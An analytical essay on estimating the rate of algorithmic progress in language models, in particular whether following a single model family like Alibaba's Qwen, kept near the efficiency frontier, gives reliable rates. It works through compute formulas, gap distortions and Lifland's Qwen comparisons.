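# How the choice of model family affects measurements of algorithmic progress

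## What algorithmic progress is and how it is read from released models

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Better model designs, training methods and data all contribute to it. Researchers usually state it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, reaching a given capability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier. "Algorithmic progress" is the common name for these efficiency gains, according to *AI software progress*, an overview page by the research organisation Epoch AI. Some authors prefer "software progress", because the total includes gains from better data, such as cleaner training text, as well as from better architectures.

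In other parts of computer science, algorithmic progress can be measured directly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "time leap" experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Researchers ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. Repeating the experiment with large language models would mean training models with old methods at today's scale, which is far too expensive to do routinely.

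Most estimates of algorithmic progress are therefore inferred from released models, and depend on which models are sampled. One proposal is to follow a single line of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, from release to release. Alternatives are to take the cheapest model at each level of capability, to use such lines only to measure the effect of extra computation, or to pool every model with usable data and correct for differences between developers.

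### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate for a language model uses only the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. For models that switch on only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

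For example, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba released in late 2024, has 72 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-72B* page. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for its main training run. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, had nearly the same number of parameters but only 7 trillion training tokens. For that model the formula gives about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.0 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's table of models.

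So the newer model used about two and a half times as much compute as the older one, although the two are the same size. Some of the newer model's advantage came from that extra compute, and only the rest can count as algorithmic progress. Every estimation method has to separate the two contributions.

The formula is an approximation. Epoch AI's documentation shows how to count operations layer by layer for models whose structure makes the approximation poor. The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers use more compute afterwards for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they publish little about how much.

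### Two readings of a pair of models

An analyst can compare how much compute an older model and a newer one took to reach the same capability. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark image classifier of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44.

The estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends a good deal on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, point out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, since early training methods could have reached it with modestly more compute. Those methods might have needed almost any amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms get nearly all of the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu put the difference in estimated pace between an easy and a hard target at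 around a factor of ten.

The other way to read algorithmic progress is to hold training compute fixed and measure how much more capable the newer model is. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and scores far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. To express that improvement in terms of compute, analysts use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older recipe would have needed to reach the newer model's score.

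Measuring algorithmic progress requires knowing how much extra compute improved performance under the older training recipe. In a worked example in his February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates the effect of compute from how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. He gets a rate of algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year.

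Real models rarely match exactly in capability or compute, so both readings need some tolerance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, on which the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about one unit. To measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, they grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. To measure how fast capability rises at a given level of compute, they grouped models whose compute lay within a factor of √2 of a reference value. They then fitted a trend to each group with at least three models. The compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, depending on the band, with a median around 10×. Capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. They present both analyses in an appendix as a sanity check, which seems right for trends that rest on so few points.

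Whichever reading we use, the two models will seldom be exactly a year apart, so we have to convert the change in compute to a yearly rate. If compute falls by a factor *r* over *m* months, the yearly factor is *r* raised to the power 12/*m*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. People usually round this to 3× a year.

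The exponent that converts a compute saving into an annual rate causes little trouble when the gap between models is long, but it can produce misleading results when the gap is short. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies an annual saving of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Over three years, the same fivefold saving would be 1.7× a year. Ho's survey uses the Grok case as a warning, because the models came from different companies and it isn't clear that any progress happened in the month between them.

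### The equation behind both readings

Ho, Denain and colleagues tie the two readings together in one line:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, and the logarithm is natural. The compute slope *k* is the number of points the score rises per unit of log compute when the recipe stays the same. The term *b* is the recipe's algorithmic quality, the part of the score that compute does not explain. Algorithmic progress is then a rise in *b* over time.

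To estimate *k* one needs models that differ in compute and in little else. Developers often supply them without meaning to. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Qwen or Meta's Llama. A generation is the part of a family that comes out together, usually in several sizes, with nearly the same recipe behind each. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 are two generations of one family. (Ho, Denain and colleagues use "family" more narrowly, and count LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 as three.)

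Suppose a developer releases two models, one trained with 10²³ FLOP that scores 1.00 and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that scores 1.46. A tenfold rise in compute is 2.3 units of natural log, so *k* is 0.46 / 2.3, or 0.2. Nine months later the developer releases a new generation of two models, trained with the same two amounts of compute, and they score 1.30 and 1.76. The slope *k* is still 0.2, and *b* has risen by 0.30.

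By the equation, the old recipe would need exp(0.30 / 0.2), or about 4.5, times as much compute to raise its score from 1.00 to 1.30. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. Equivalently, the new recipe would reach the old score of 1.00 with about 4.5 times less compute. A gain of 4.5× over nine months is 4.5^(12/9), or about 7.4×, a year.

Two features of the example carry over to real estimates. First, the slope *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it greatly change the estimate. If *k* were 0.12 instead of 0.2, the same rise of 0.30 in *b* would mean a factor of 12. Second, *b* is a remainder, so it includes anything that raises a score without entering the compute count, whether or not anyone would call it a better algorithm.

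The two readings also agree only because the lines for the two generations are parallel. If a new recipe makes compute more productive, *k* changes, and the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho's survey describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge the problem but assume a constant slope because they have too few models at widely different scales to test that assumption.

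### Frontiers and catch-up

The capability frontier at any date consists of the most capable models in the world, regardless of how much compute they took to train. The efficiency frontier consists of the models that reached their level of capability with the least training compute so far. A small model that matches last year's best with a tenth of the compute is on the efficiency frontier but may be far below the capability frontier. The first model to reach a new level of capability is also on the efficiency frontier, even if its developer wasted most of the compute, because no other model has yet reached that level with less.

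People ask about two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier is how far better algorithms raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress matters most for who else can build a model. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, argues that as the compute needed falls, rules that apply above a threshold of training compute have to keep lowering that threshold, and dangerous training runs may eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. Progress at the frontier matters more for what the leading developers can do next.

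Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce catch-up without raising the best capability available. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho's survey cites, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. As catch-up, this is a saving of about thirtyfold, but it would have been impossible if someone had not trained BERT first.

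Catch-up is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier, because both models in the comparison exist. Frontier progress has to be measured against a training run that never took place, such as GPT-4's recipe with ten times GPT-4's compute. Measuring it from released models requires extrapolating an estimate of *k* beyond the sizes that developers trained.

### Few usable models, many different answers

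Each model in such a dataset needs a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a capability score. Release dates are easy to find, but companies often keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to compare over time because models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within a year or two, so an old model and a new one may have no informative test in common.

Composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 42 benchmarks, partly fix this. Qwen2.5-72B scores 130 on it, against 166 for GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026. Qwen2.5-72B also has a compute estimate and a release date, which makes it a complete data point. Many better-known models lack at least one of these three values.

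Many models have to be left out of these estimates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered evaluations of more than 400 language models but could use about 231. Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale covers 179 models, but only three generations, with four models each, had enough members for their main estimate of the compute slope.

Unsurprisingly, the published rates disagree. The estimate of about 3× a year from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues was the standard figure for some time, but it covers only the main training run and the years 2012 to 2023, so it is better treated now as a historical estimate. At the high end, Aaron Scher's headline estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is 60× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) still cites the range from 3× to 60×.

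Over two years, progress of 3× a year cuts the compute needed to train a given capability by a factor of 9, while 60× a year cuts it by a factor of 3,600. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli measures this rate mainly by the compute needed to run models and checks it against training-based rates. He too finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

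Ho's survey is the most useful single attempt to weigh the estimates against each other. The estimates' error bars span about 1.1× to 300× a year. His own best guess is around 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he says these numbers might change from one day to the next. He is persuaded that progress is at least "several times per year" because the results of quite different methods are all consistent with it. That is reasonable evidence, but limited, because the methods draw on overlapping sets of models and share some of the same gaps.

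The studies disagree partly because they cover different years and stages of training, and partly because they sample different models. Ho, Denain and colleagues illustrate the effect of the sample by running the same calculation on two selections from the same data, with the same capability scores and value of *k*. They found that *b* rose about 6× a year among models at the capability frontier, and about 9× a year among the models with the highest *b* of their day, which is close to following the efficiency frontier.

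## Why a family should be near the efficiency frontier at every release

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, needed a rate of algorithmic progress for a forecast of AI timelines. In notes from early May 2025, he looked for a model family whose newer models he could compare with older ones of similar training compute. Qwen was by far the best he found, because it had many data points and its models generally looked close to the state of the art in compute efficiency when they came out.

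He compared models with others that had used similar amounts of compute, regardless of how they ranked among the world's most capable models. He left out several generations of Meta's Llama because they were not state of the art in their compute class.

Many data points clearly help, but it is less obvious why the family should also be efficient, because a developer that always wastes two thirds of its compute could still improve as fast as anyone else. Lifland gives no argument for this requirement. The derivation below is an independent reconstruction, and he may have had something simpler in mind.

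### How a changing gap distorts the rate

Let *E* be the compute that the most efficient recipe of a given date needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If *E* falls by a factor of *R* each year, then *R* is the rate of algorithmic progress we want to know.

Most new models use more compute than *E*. The gap at release, *G*, is a new model's training compute divided by the compute that the most efficient recipe of that date would need for the same capability. A model on the efficiency frontier has a gap of 1, and a model with a gap of 3 used three times as much compute as necessary.

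Suppose a model in some family reaches a capability with a gap of *G*₁, and a newer model in the family reaches it *T* years later with a gap of *G*₂.

older model's compute = *G*₁ × *E*

newer model's compute = *G*₂ × *E* / *R*^*T*

Dividing the first line by the second gives a total saving of *R*^*T* × (*G*₁/*G*₂). Converting this to a yearly factor gives

measured rate = *R* × (*G*₁/*G*₂)^(1/*T*)

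The same formula holds for the compute-equivalent gain between two models of equal compute, as long as each recipe's gap is the same at every scale.

The table shows the rate an analyst would measure from a family whose gap to the efficiency frontier stays the same, narrows or widens. The true rate in each case is 4× a year, about what Lifland estimated from the Qwen models.

| Gap at first release | Gap at last release | Measured over seven months | Measured over three years |
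|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4× a year | 4× a year |
| 3 | 1 | 26× a year | 5.8× a year |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6× a year | 2.8× a year |

A family that is always three times less efficient than the best models still gives the right rate of progress, because a constant gap cancels out. If the gap changes, the estimate can be badly wrong, especially over a short period. If a developer closes a threefold gap in seven months, its models appear to improve at 26× a year. If it falls behind by a factor of three in the same time, the measured rate drops below 1, meaning that its models appear to become less efficient.

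So the gap has to be constant but doesn't have to be small, although it is much easier to verify that a gap is small than that it is constant. A gap can't be less than 1, so if it never exceeded 1.5, it never changed by more than a factor of 1.5. With a true rate of 4×, the measured rate over three years would then be between 3.5× and 4.6×. Over seven months it would be between 2× and 8×, which is still poor but better than 0.6× to 26×. If the gap could have been anywhere from 1 to 10, even a three-year comparison could give a rate anywhere from 1.9× to 8.6×.

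A large gap is also harder to measure. An analyst compares a model's score with the best score among models of similar compute, then uses the compute slope *k* to convert the shortfall into compute. With the two values of *k* from the earlier worked example, 0.2 and 0.12, a shortfall of 0.02 points means a gap of about 1.1 or 1.2, so it hardly matters which value is right. A shortfall of 0.4 points means a gap of 7 with the first value and 28 with the second. We could therefore rarely be confident that a family far from the frontier had stayed equally far from it.

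Economists face the same problem when they compare productivity between countries. In *Long-run productivity trends*, Krüger (2020) treats a country's productivity change as the product of two factors: a shift in the frontier of what the best producers can do, and a change in the country's distance from that frontier. These correspond to *R*^*T* and *G*₁/*G*₂. Krüger points out that growth accounting, the traditional method, can identify the frontier shift only when the country's distance from the frontier does not change.

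His data on 93 countries from 1970 to 2014 show that the two factors can move in opposite directions. In the later part of the period, productivity grew in the worst-performing tenth of countries because they were catching up, while the part of the frontier relevant to them moved backwards. Inferring the frontier's movement from those countries' growth would have given the wrong direction.

### Checking a release against its rivals

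To check a family's gap at a given date, we need other models from about the same time. September 2023 is convenient because Alibaba and several other developers released models with almost the same capability that month. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Alibaba's Qwen-14B scores 112.6, Mistral 7B scores 111.8, and Falcon-180B and InternLM-20B both score 111.7. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions.

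Qwen-14B scores slightly higher than Falcon-180B with about a thirteenth of the parameters, but Mistral 7B nearly matches Qwen-14B with half the parameters. If Mistral 7B and Qwen-14B trained on the same number of tokens, Mistral 7B used half the compute, and Qwen-14B was about a factor of 2 from the efficiency frontier. If Mistral 7B trained on more tokens, the gap was smaller. The scores are also rough, and Epoch AI's range for Qwen-14B runs from about 105 to 117.

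That makes it plausible that the first Qwen generation was near the frontier. But if it was behind by a factor of 2 and the family closed that gap completely over 18 months, a true rate of 4× a year would be measured as 6.3×. Comparing a model only with clearly inefficient rivals such as Falcon-180B would hide such a gap.

Outsiders can also see only part of the frontier. So much training compute is kept secret that the most efficient model with a public compute estimate may not be the most efficient model overall. For example, Aaron Scher of MIRI thinks OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level of capability first, with less compute, but there is no good compute estimate for o1 and his dataset leaves it out. A family that stays close to the visible frontier tracks only that frontier's progress. If secret training methods pulled further ahead of it over the same years, the family's trend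 would understate progress at the leading companies.

### Choosing a family in hindsight

Most people notice a model family when its latest models are impressive, but if we choose a family for that reason, any error will almost always overstate progress. We would know that *G*₂ is close to 1, but only that *G*₁ is at least 1, so the ratio *G*₁/*G*₂ would be at least about 1 and possibly much more.

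This happens even if no family is catching up on average. Suppose ten families have gaps that vary over time between 1 and 9 and are typically about 3, and that a family's gap today is unrelated to its gap two years ago. An analyst picks the family with the smallest gap today, which will be close to 1. Two years ago, that family's gap was probably about 3. If the true rate is 4× a year, the analyst measures 4 × √3, or 6.9× a year. Real developers probably keep some of their advantage from one release to the next, which would reduce the overstatement but not eliminate it.

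Choosing a family because its first models were famous causes the opposite error. *G*₁ is then close to 1 while *G*₂ could be anything, so the trend tends to understate progress.

Scher's work for MIRI contains an example of an inefficient starting point. It tracks which model reaches each level of capability with the least compute, regardless of developer. For one level, the first model in his data was xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. The difference arose because Grok 3 was far from the efficiency frontier.

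Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving Scher's results. He said both were widely believed to have made up for poor algorithms with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, his weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and his median stayed at 16×. Shah agreed that his own claim had been wrong, though he still thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of two models.

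So a bad starting point distorted Scher's overall estimate less than Shah expected. But the problem is harder to avoid when following a single family. Scher could average over a dozen levels of capability with different starting points, and take a median to limit the influence of unusual ones. A single family has only one first release, and if that release was far from the efficiency frontier, every comparison that starts there includes the error.

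Lifland's criterion avoids the trap if we apply it as he worded it, because it concerns how efficient the models in general were on release, including the early ones. Still, he formed this impression in 2025, looking back at models released since 2023. He left out Qwen3, the newest generation, because Alibaba trained it using distillation, so the most impressive models at the time did not set his end point. Scher used a similar criterion when he chose two Qwen models for a sanity check, partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency at release.

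### What many releases add

Even in a family with no trend in its gap, some releases will be better than others. Fitting a line through several releases averages out part of this variation. How much it averages out depends on how many releases there are and how long a period they cover.

Suppose an analyst plots the logarithm of the compute needed for a fixed capability against release date and fits a straight line. If *n* releases are evenly spaced over *S* years, and individual releases typically deviate from the line by σ in log units, the standard error of the slope is

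(σ / *S*) × √(12(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)))

The span *S* divides the whole expression, so doubling it halves the error. The number of releases matters much less. Going from two to three makes no difference, because the middle release falls on the average date and so doesn't affect the slope.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives some idea of how large σ is. It analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, adjusting each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for compute, release period and developer. Among major developers, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve on a log scale, σ corresponds to a factor of about 4.

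That is probably too pessimistic for the main releases of one family, because the data include fine-tuned and specialised models. The table assumes a typical deviation of a factor of 2 and a true rate of 4× a year.

| Releases | Span | Range within one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 months | 2.2× to 7.2× a year |
| 10 | 18 months | 2.5× to 6.3× a year |
| 28 | 18 months | 3.0× to 5.4× a year |
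| 5 | 3 years | 3.0× to 5.4× a year |

Five releases spread over three years give as precise an estimate as 28 releases in 18 months. If the typical deviation were a factor of 4, five releases in 18 months would give a range of 1.2× to 13×, which is too wide to be useful.

A longer span also reduces the effect of any change in the gap, because the ratio *G*₁/*G*₂ enters the measured rate with an exponent of 1/*T*. This strengthens the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b in Ho's survey for Epoch AI, since the two models are about five years apart. Even if OpenAI's gap had changed by a factor of 3 in that time, the yearly rate would be off by only about 25%. The drawback is that the rate of progress may have changed during a long span, and the line gives only its average.

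If a family's training recipe was unusually good in one generation, all the model sizes in that generation benefit, so seven sizes released together are closer to one observation of the trend than to seven. Lifland was aware of this and marked two of his own comparisons as correlated.

Having several model sizes also makes it easier to compare generations at similar compute. Developers tend to increase compute from one generation to the next, so the newer model that matches an older one's compute is often smaller. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B used far more compute than Qwen2-72B. A model trained on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would need about 29 billion parameters to match Qwen2-72B's compute, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 comes close. With only the two 72-billion-parameter models, the analyst would have to assume a value of *k* to remove the effect of the extra compute.

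Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that compute and algorithms have both improved rapidly over time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Comparing models of different sizes within one generation avoids this problem.

Many releases also let an analyst check the family's gap to the frontier repeatedly, by comparing each release with models from outside the family that came out around the same time, as in the September 2023 example. The family's own data can't show whether the gap has changed. If a developer's gap closed by the same factor every six months, its releases would fall on a straight line with small residuals and a narrow standard error, but the slope would still be wrong.

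### Can one developer stand for the field?

Alibaba has its own data, engineers and priorities, so its models may not have improved at the same pace as everyone else's. Developers differ a lot in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Their regression coefficients imply a factor of about 7 for Qwen, with a margin of error of roughly threefold in either direction.

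These differences distort the family method's results only if they change over time. If a developer was always seven times as efficient as small rivals, or always a ninth as efficient as Microsoft, the gap cancels out. Mertens and colleagues give each developer a single efficiency factor for the whole period, and say they have too few observations to test whether the factors changed.

Their estimates raise doubts about Lifland's premise. If Microsoft's recipes were more than eight times as efficient as Qwen's on average, Qwen was not especially near the frontier. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from the way we count compute. Its Phi models are known for training on synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models, and the usual formula leaves out the compute used for those models. MMLU-Pro is also only one test. Even so, the estimates are a good reason not to assume that Qwen was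 near the frontier. If a gap of that size had closed over 18 months, a true rate of 4× would have been measured as about 17×.

If a family was near the frontier throughout, the objection is much weaker, whether Alibaba invented the improvements or copied them. To stay within a factor of 1.5 of the best recipe while that recipe improves at 4× a year, a developer has to improve at nearly the same rate over any reasonably long period. A competent imitator would be as useful for measuring progress as a pioneer, and perhaps more useful, since it is less likely to depend on a single lucky breakthrough.

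Following one developer also avoids the assumption, common in pooled estimates, that every lab's algorithms and data are equally good at any given time. Ho admits in his survey for Epoch AI that one of his own papers implicitly made this assumption, which he calls "clearly false". It can bias a pooled estimate if developers with better algorithms and data tend to use more or less compute than others. Using a single family largely avoids this problem, but the estimate then depends on that developer's position relative to the rest.

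The objection is stronger for particular skills. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the spread between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186×, compared with 41× in the original analysis. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. A family could therefore stay near the frontier on general knowledge while quickly closing its gap in mathematics, and an analyst who checked only general knowledge would misread the mathematics results. Analysts need to check a family's gap to the frontier on the same benchmarks they use to measure the trend.

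Comparing families from different developers would also help. If two families stayed near the frontier over the same years and gave similar rates of progress, the result would be hard to attribute to one company catching up. If the rates differed by more than their standard errors, at least one family's distance from the frontier must have changed, and the analyst would know to look for that change.

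## What the Qwen models show and which other families would qualify

Lifland compared newer Qwen models with older ones, both at similar training compute and at fixed benchmark scores. His best guess from the comparisons at similar compute was that Alibaba's algorithms had improved by about 4× a year. He called this highly uncertain because he had few data points.

### Lifland's Qwen comparisons

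He made four comparisons at similar compute. The last column converts each one to a yearly rate.

| Time between models | Compute-equivalent gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | almost 4 | almost 11× |
| 7 months, slightly more compute for the newer model | well over 2 | above 3.3× |
| 3 months | little | about 1× |
| 3 months | little | about 1× |

Lifland considers the two three-month comparisons correlated, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. In the second row, the newer model had about a fifth more compute. If the gain of 2 includes the benefit of that extra compute, the lower limit falls to 2.4× a year.

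Simply pooling the comparisons gives roughly his answer. If we count the three-month comparisons as a single comparison with no gain, and treat "well over 2" as exactly 2, the gains multiply to 8× over 17 months, or 4.3× a year.

But the comparisons probably overlap. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in February 2024, Qwen2 in June and Qwen2.5 in September, so the seven-month comparisons presumably run from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5 and the three-month ones from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. A dataset from Epoch AI contains a pair that fits the second row. Qwen1.5-72B took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Qwen2.5-14B took about a fifth more, 1.6 × 10²⁴.

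If that is right, the three slow months are already part of the seven, and pooling the comparisons counts them twice. The seven-month comparisons alone range from about 3× to 11× a year, with a midpoint nearer 6× than 4×. Nearly all of the improvement would also have come in the four months between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2. A fourfold gain in four months is equivalent to 64× a year, which looks more like the result of one much better training recipe, or an inefficient starting point, than a steady trend.

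Lifland found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by 3× to 10× a year on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by more than 10× a year on mathematics and coding. These rates come from a seven-month interval, so the savings he observed on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were only about 1.9× to 3.8×. An error of 1.5× in one of those savings would change the yearly rate by a factor of 2.

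He gave the mathematics and coding results only a little weight, although his forecast was largely about AI systems that write software. He would have preferred benchmarks of longer programming tasks, but couldn't find enough data on smaller models to measure efficiency. He suspected progress on such tasks was at least a bit faster than on MMLU.

### Pairs from different developers

Lifland also compared models across companies. Recomputing the rates from the figures he lists changes two of the three.

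| Pair | Training compute (FLOP) | Time | Lifland's rate | Recomputed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 | 2 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 21 months | above 2.8× | above 2.8× |
| Chinchilla to Qwen-14B | 5.76 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²³ | 18 months | about 2.8× | 1.7× |
| GPT-4 to Qwen2-72B | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ | 7 or 15 months | about 30× | 28× or 4.7× |

The DeepSeek-V3 figure is a lower limit because that model was clearly better than GPT-4, on MMLU and elsewhere.

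Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, scored 67.6% on MMLU, and Qwen-14B scored 66.3% in September 2023. Lifland's figure of 2.8× looks like an arithmetic error. It should be 1.7×, or slightly less because Qwen-14B scored a little lower. However, the comparison with Mistral 7B suggested that Qwen-14B may have been a factor of 2 from the efficiency frontier. Correcting for that would coincidentally bring the rate back to 2.8×.

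The rate for the third pair depends on which GPT-4 he meant. He dates it to November 2023, but the compute estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and its June update. OpenAI's November release was GPT-4 Turbo, for which Epoch AI has no compute estimate. The rate is 4.7× a year measured from March 2023 and 7× measured from the June update. If he meant GPT-4 Turbo, we can't compute a rate. The 30× figure is therefore not good evidence of fast progress.

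Pairs like these are risky because developers differ widely in efficiency. In an extreme case described in a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models matched the 2023 Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter could identify almost no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain the difference. An analyst who compared Gopher with Cerebras-GPT would conclude that efficiency had fallen by a factor of 10 in about 15 months.

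### From 4× to 6.3×

Lifland's overall estimate also started from 4× a year, but he based that figure on more than the Qwen models. His fixed-performance estimates on general tests were mostly between 2.5× and 3.5×, and the matched Qwen models gave about 4×. Results for mathematics and coding raised the average somewhat.

Lifland set aside a much higher estimate based on prices. The price of running a model at a given level of performance had fallen by a median of 40× a year. If price is proportional to a model's size, and developers increase training data in proportion to size, training compute rises with the square of price, which would imply progress of 40², or 1,600×, a year. He thought the true figure was far lower, because developers had distilled small models from larger ones, trained them on more data than is compute-optimal to make them cheap to run, and tuned them to the benchmarks.

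He then raised the 4× figure because some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, as the Transformer does compared with the LSTM. None of his estimates captured this effect, which he guessed might make progress a third faster. He applied this increase on a logarithmic scale. At 4× a year, the compute needed halves twice a year. A third more is 2.67 halvings, which gives 2^2.67, or about 6.3× a year. Multiplying 4× by one and a third would have given 5.3×.

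Lifland was highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment, and the Qwen models can't be used to test it because the largest in his comparisons used at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The adjustment's effect compounds over time. After three years, progress at 4× a year reduces the compute needed by a factor of 64, and progress at 6.3× a year by a factor of 250.

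As a check, Lifland compared his result with informal estimates from Anson Ho and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Both thought that better algorithms accounted for about half of overall progress and growing compute for the rest. Lifland put compute growth at 4.5× a year, so an equal contribution from algorithms would also be 4.5×. His own estimate of 6.3× implies that algorithms contributed 55% of progress.

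### Was Qwen near the efficiency frontier?

The compute estimates in the table below come from the Epoch AI dataset, and the capability scores come from a newer Epoch AI table. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and some versions that Alibaba released are not included. The token counts for Qwen, Qwen1.5 and Qwen3 equal training compute divided by six times the number of active parameters.

| Generation | Release | Sizes | Tokens (trillions) | Model scored | Compute (FLOP) | Score |
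|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sep 2023 | 1.8, 7, 14 | 2.4–3 | 14B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 112.6 |
| Qwen1.5 | Feb 2024 | 7, 14, 32, 72, 110 | 3–4 | none (compute is for 72B) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Qwen2 | Jun 2024 | 72 | 7 | 72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Sep 2024 | 7, 14, 32, 72 | 18 | 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.1 |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | 8, 14, 30, 32, 235 | 36 | 235B (22B active) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
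| Qwen3 update | Jul 2025 | 235 | 36 | 235B Thinking | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 144.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | about 1,000 | – | Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 143.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 9, 27, 35, 397 | – | Plus | – | 147.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | Mar 2026 | 35, others not listed | – | Plus | – | 149.4 |
| Qwen3.7 | May 2026 | – | – | Max | – | 153.6 |
| Qwen3.8 | Aug 2026 | – | – | Max | – | 156.4 |

A release's score rarely matches a rival's exactly, so we need a rough conversion from points to compute to estimate the gap between them. Among the original LLaMA models, ten times as much compute corresponded to about 12 more points. The figure was 15 for Llama 2 and 9 for Llama 3.1. We use 12 in the estimates below.

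| Qwen model | Rival | Rival's compute relative to Qwen's | Rival's score relative to Qwen's | Qwen's estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Sep 2023 | Llama 2-70B, Jul 2023 | 3.2 times | 1.0 higher | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B, Jun 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | one third | 0.8 lower | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | one eighth | 4.5 lower | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 0.7 times | 0.1 higher | 1.4 |
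| Qwen3-235B Thinking, Jul 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 0.8 times | 2.8 lower | 1 |

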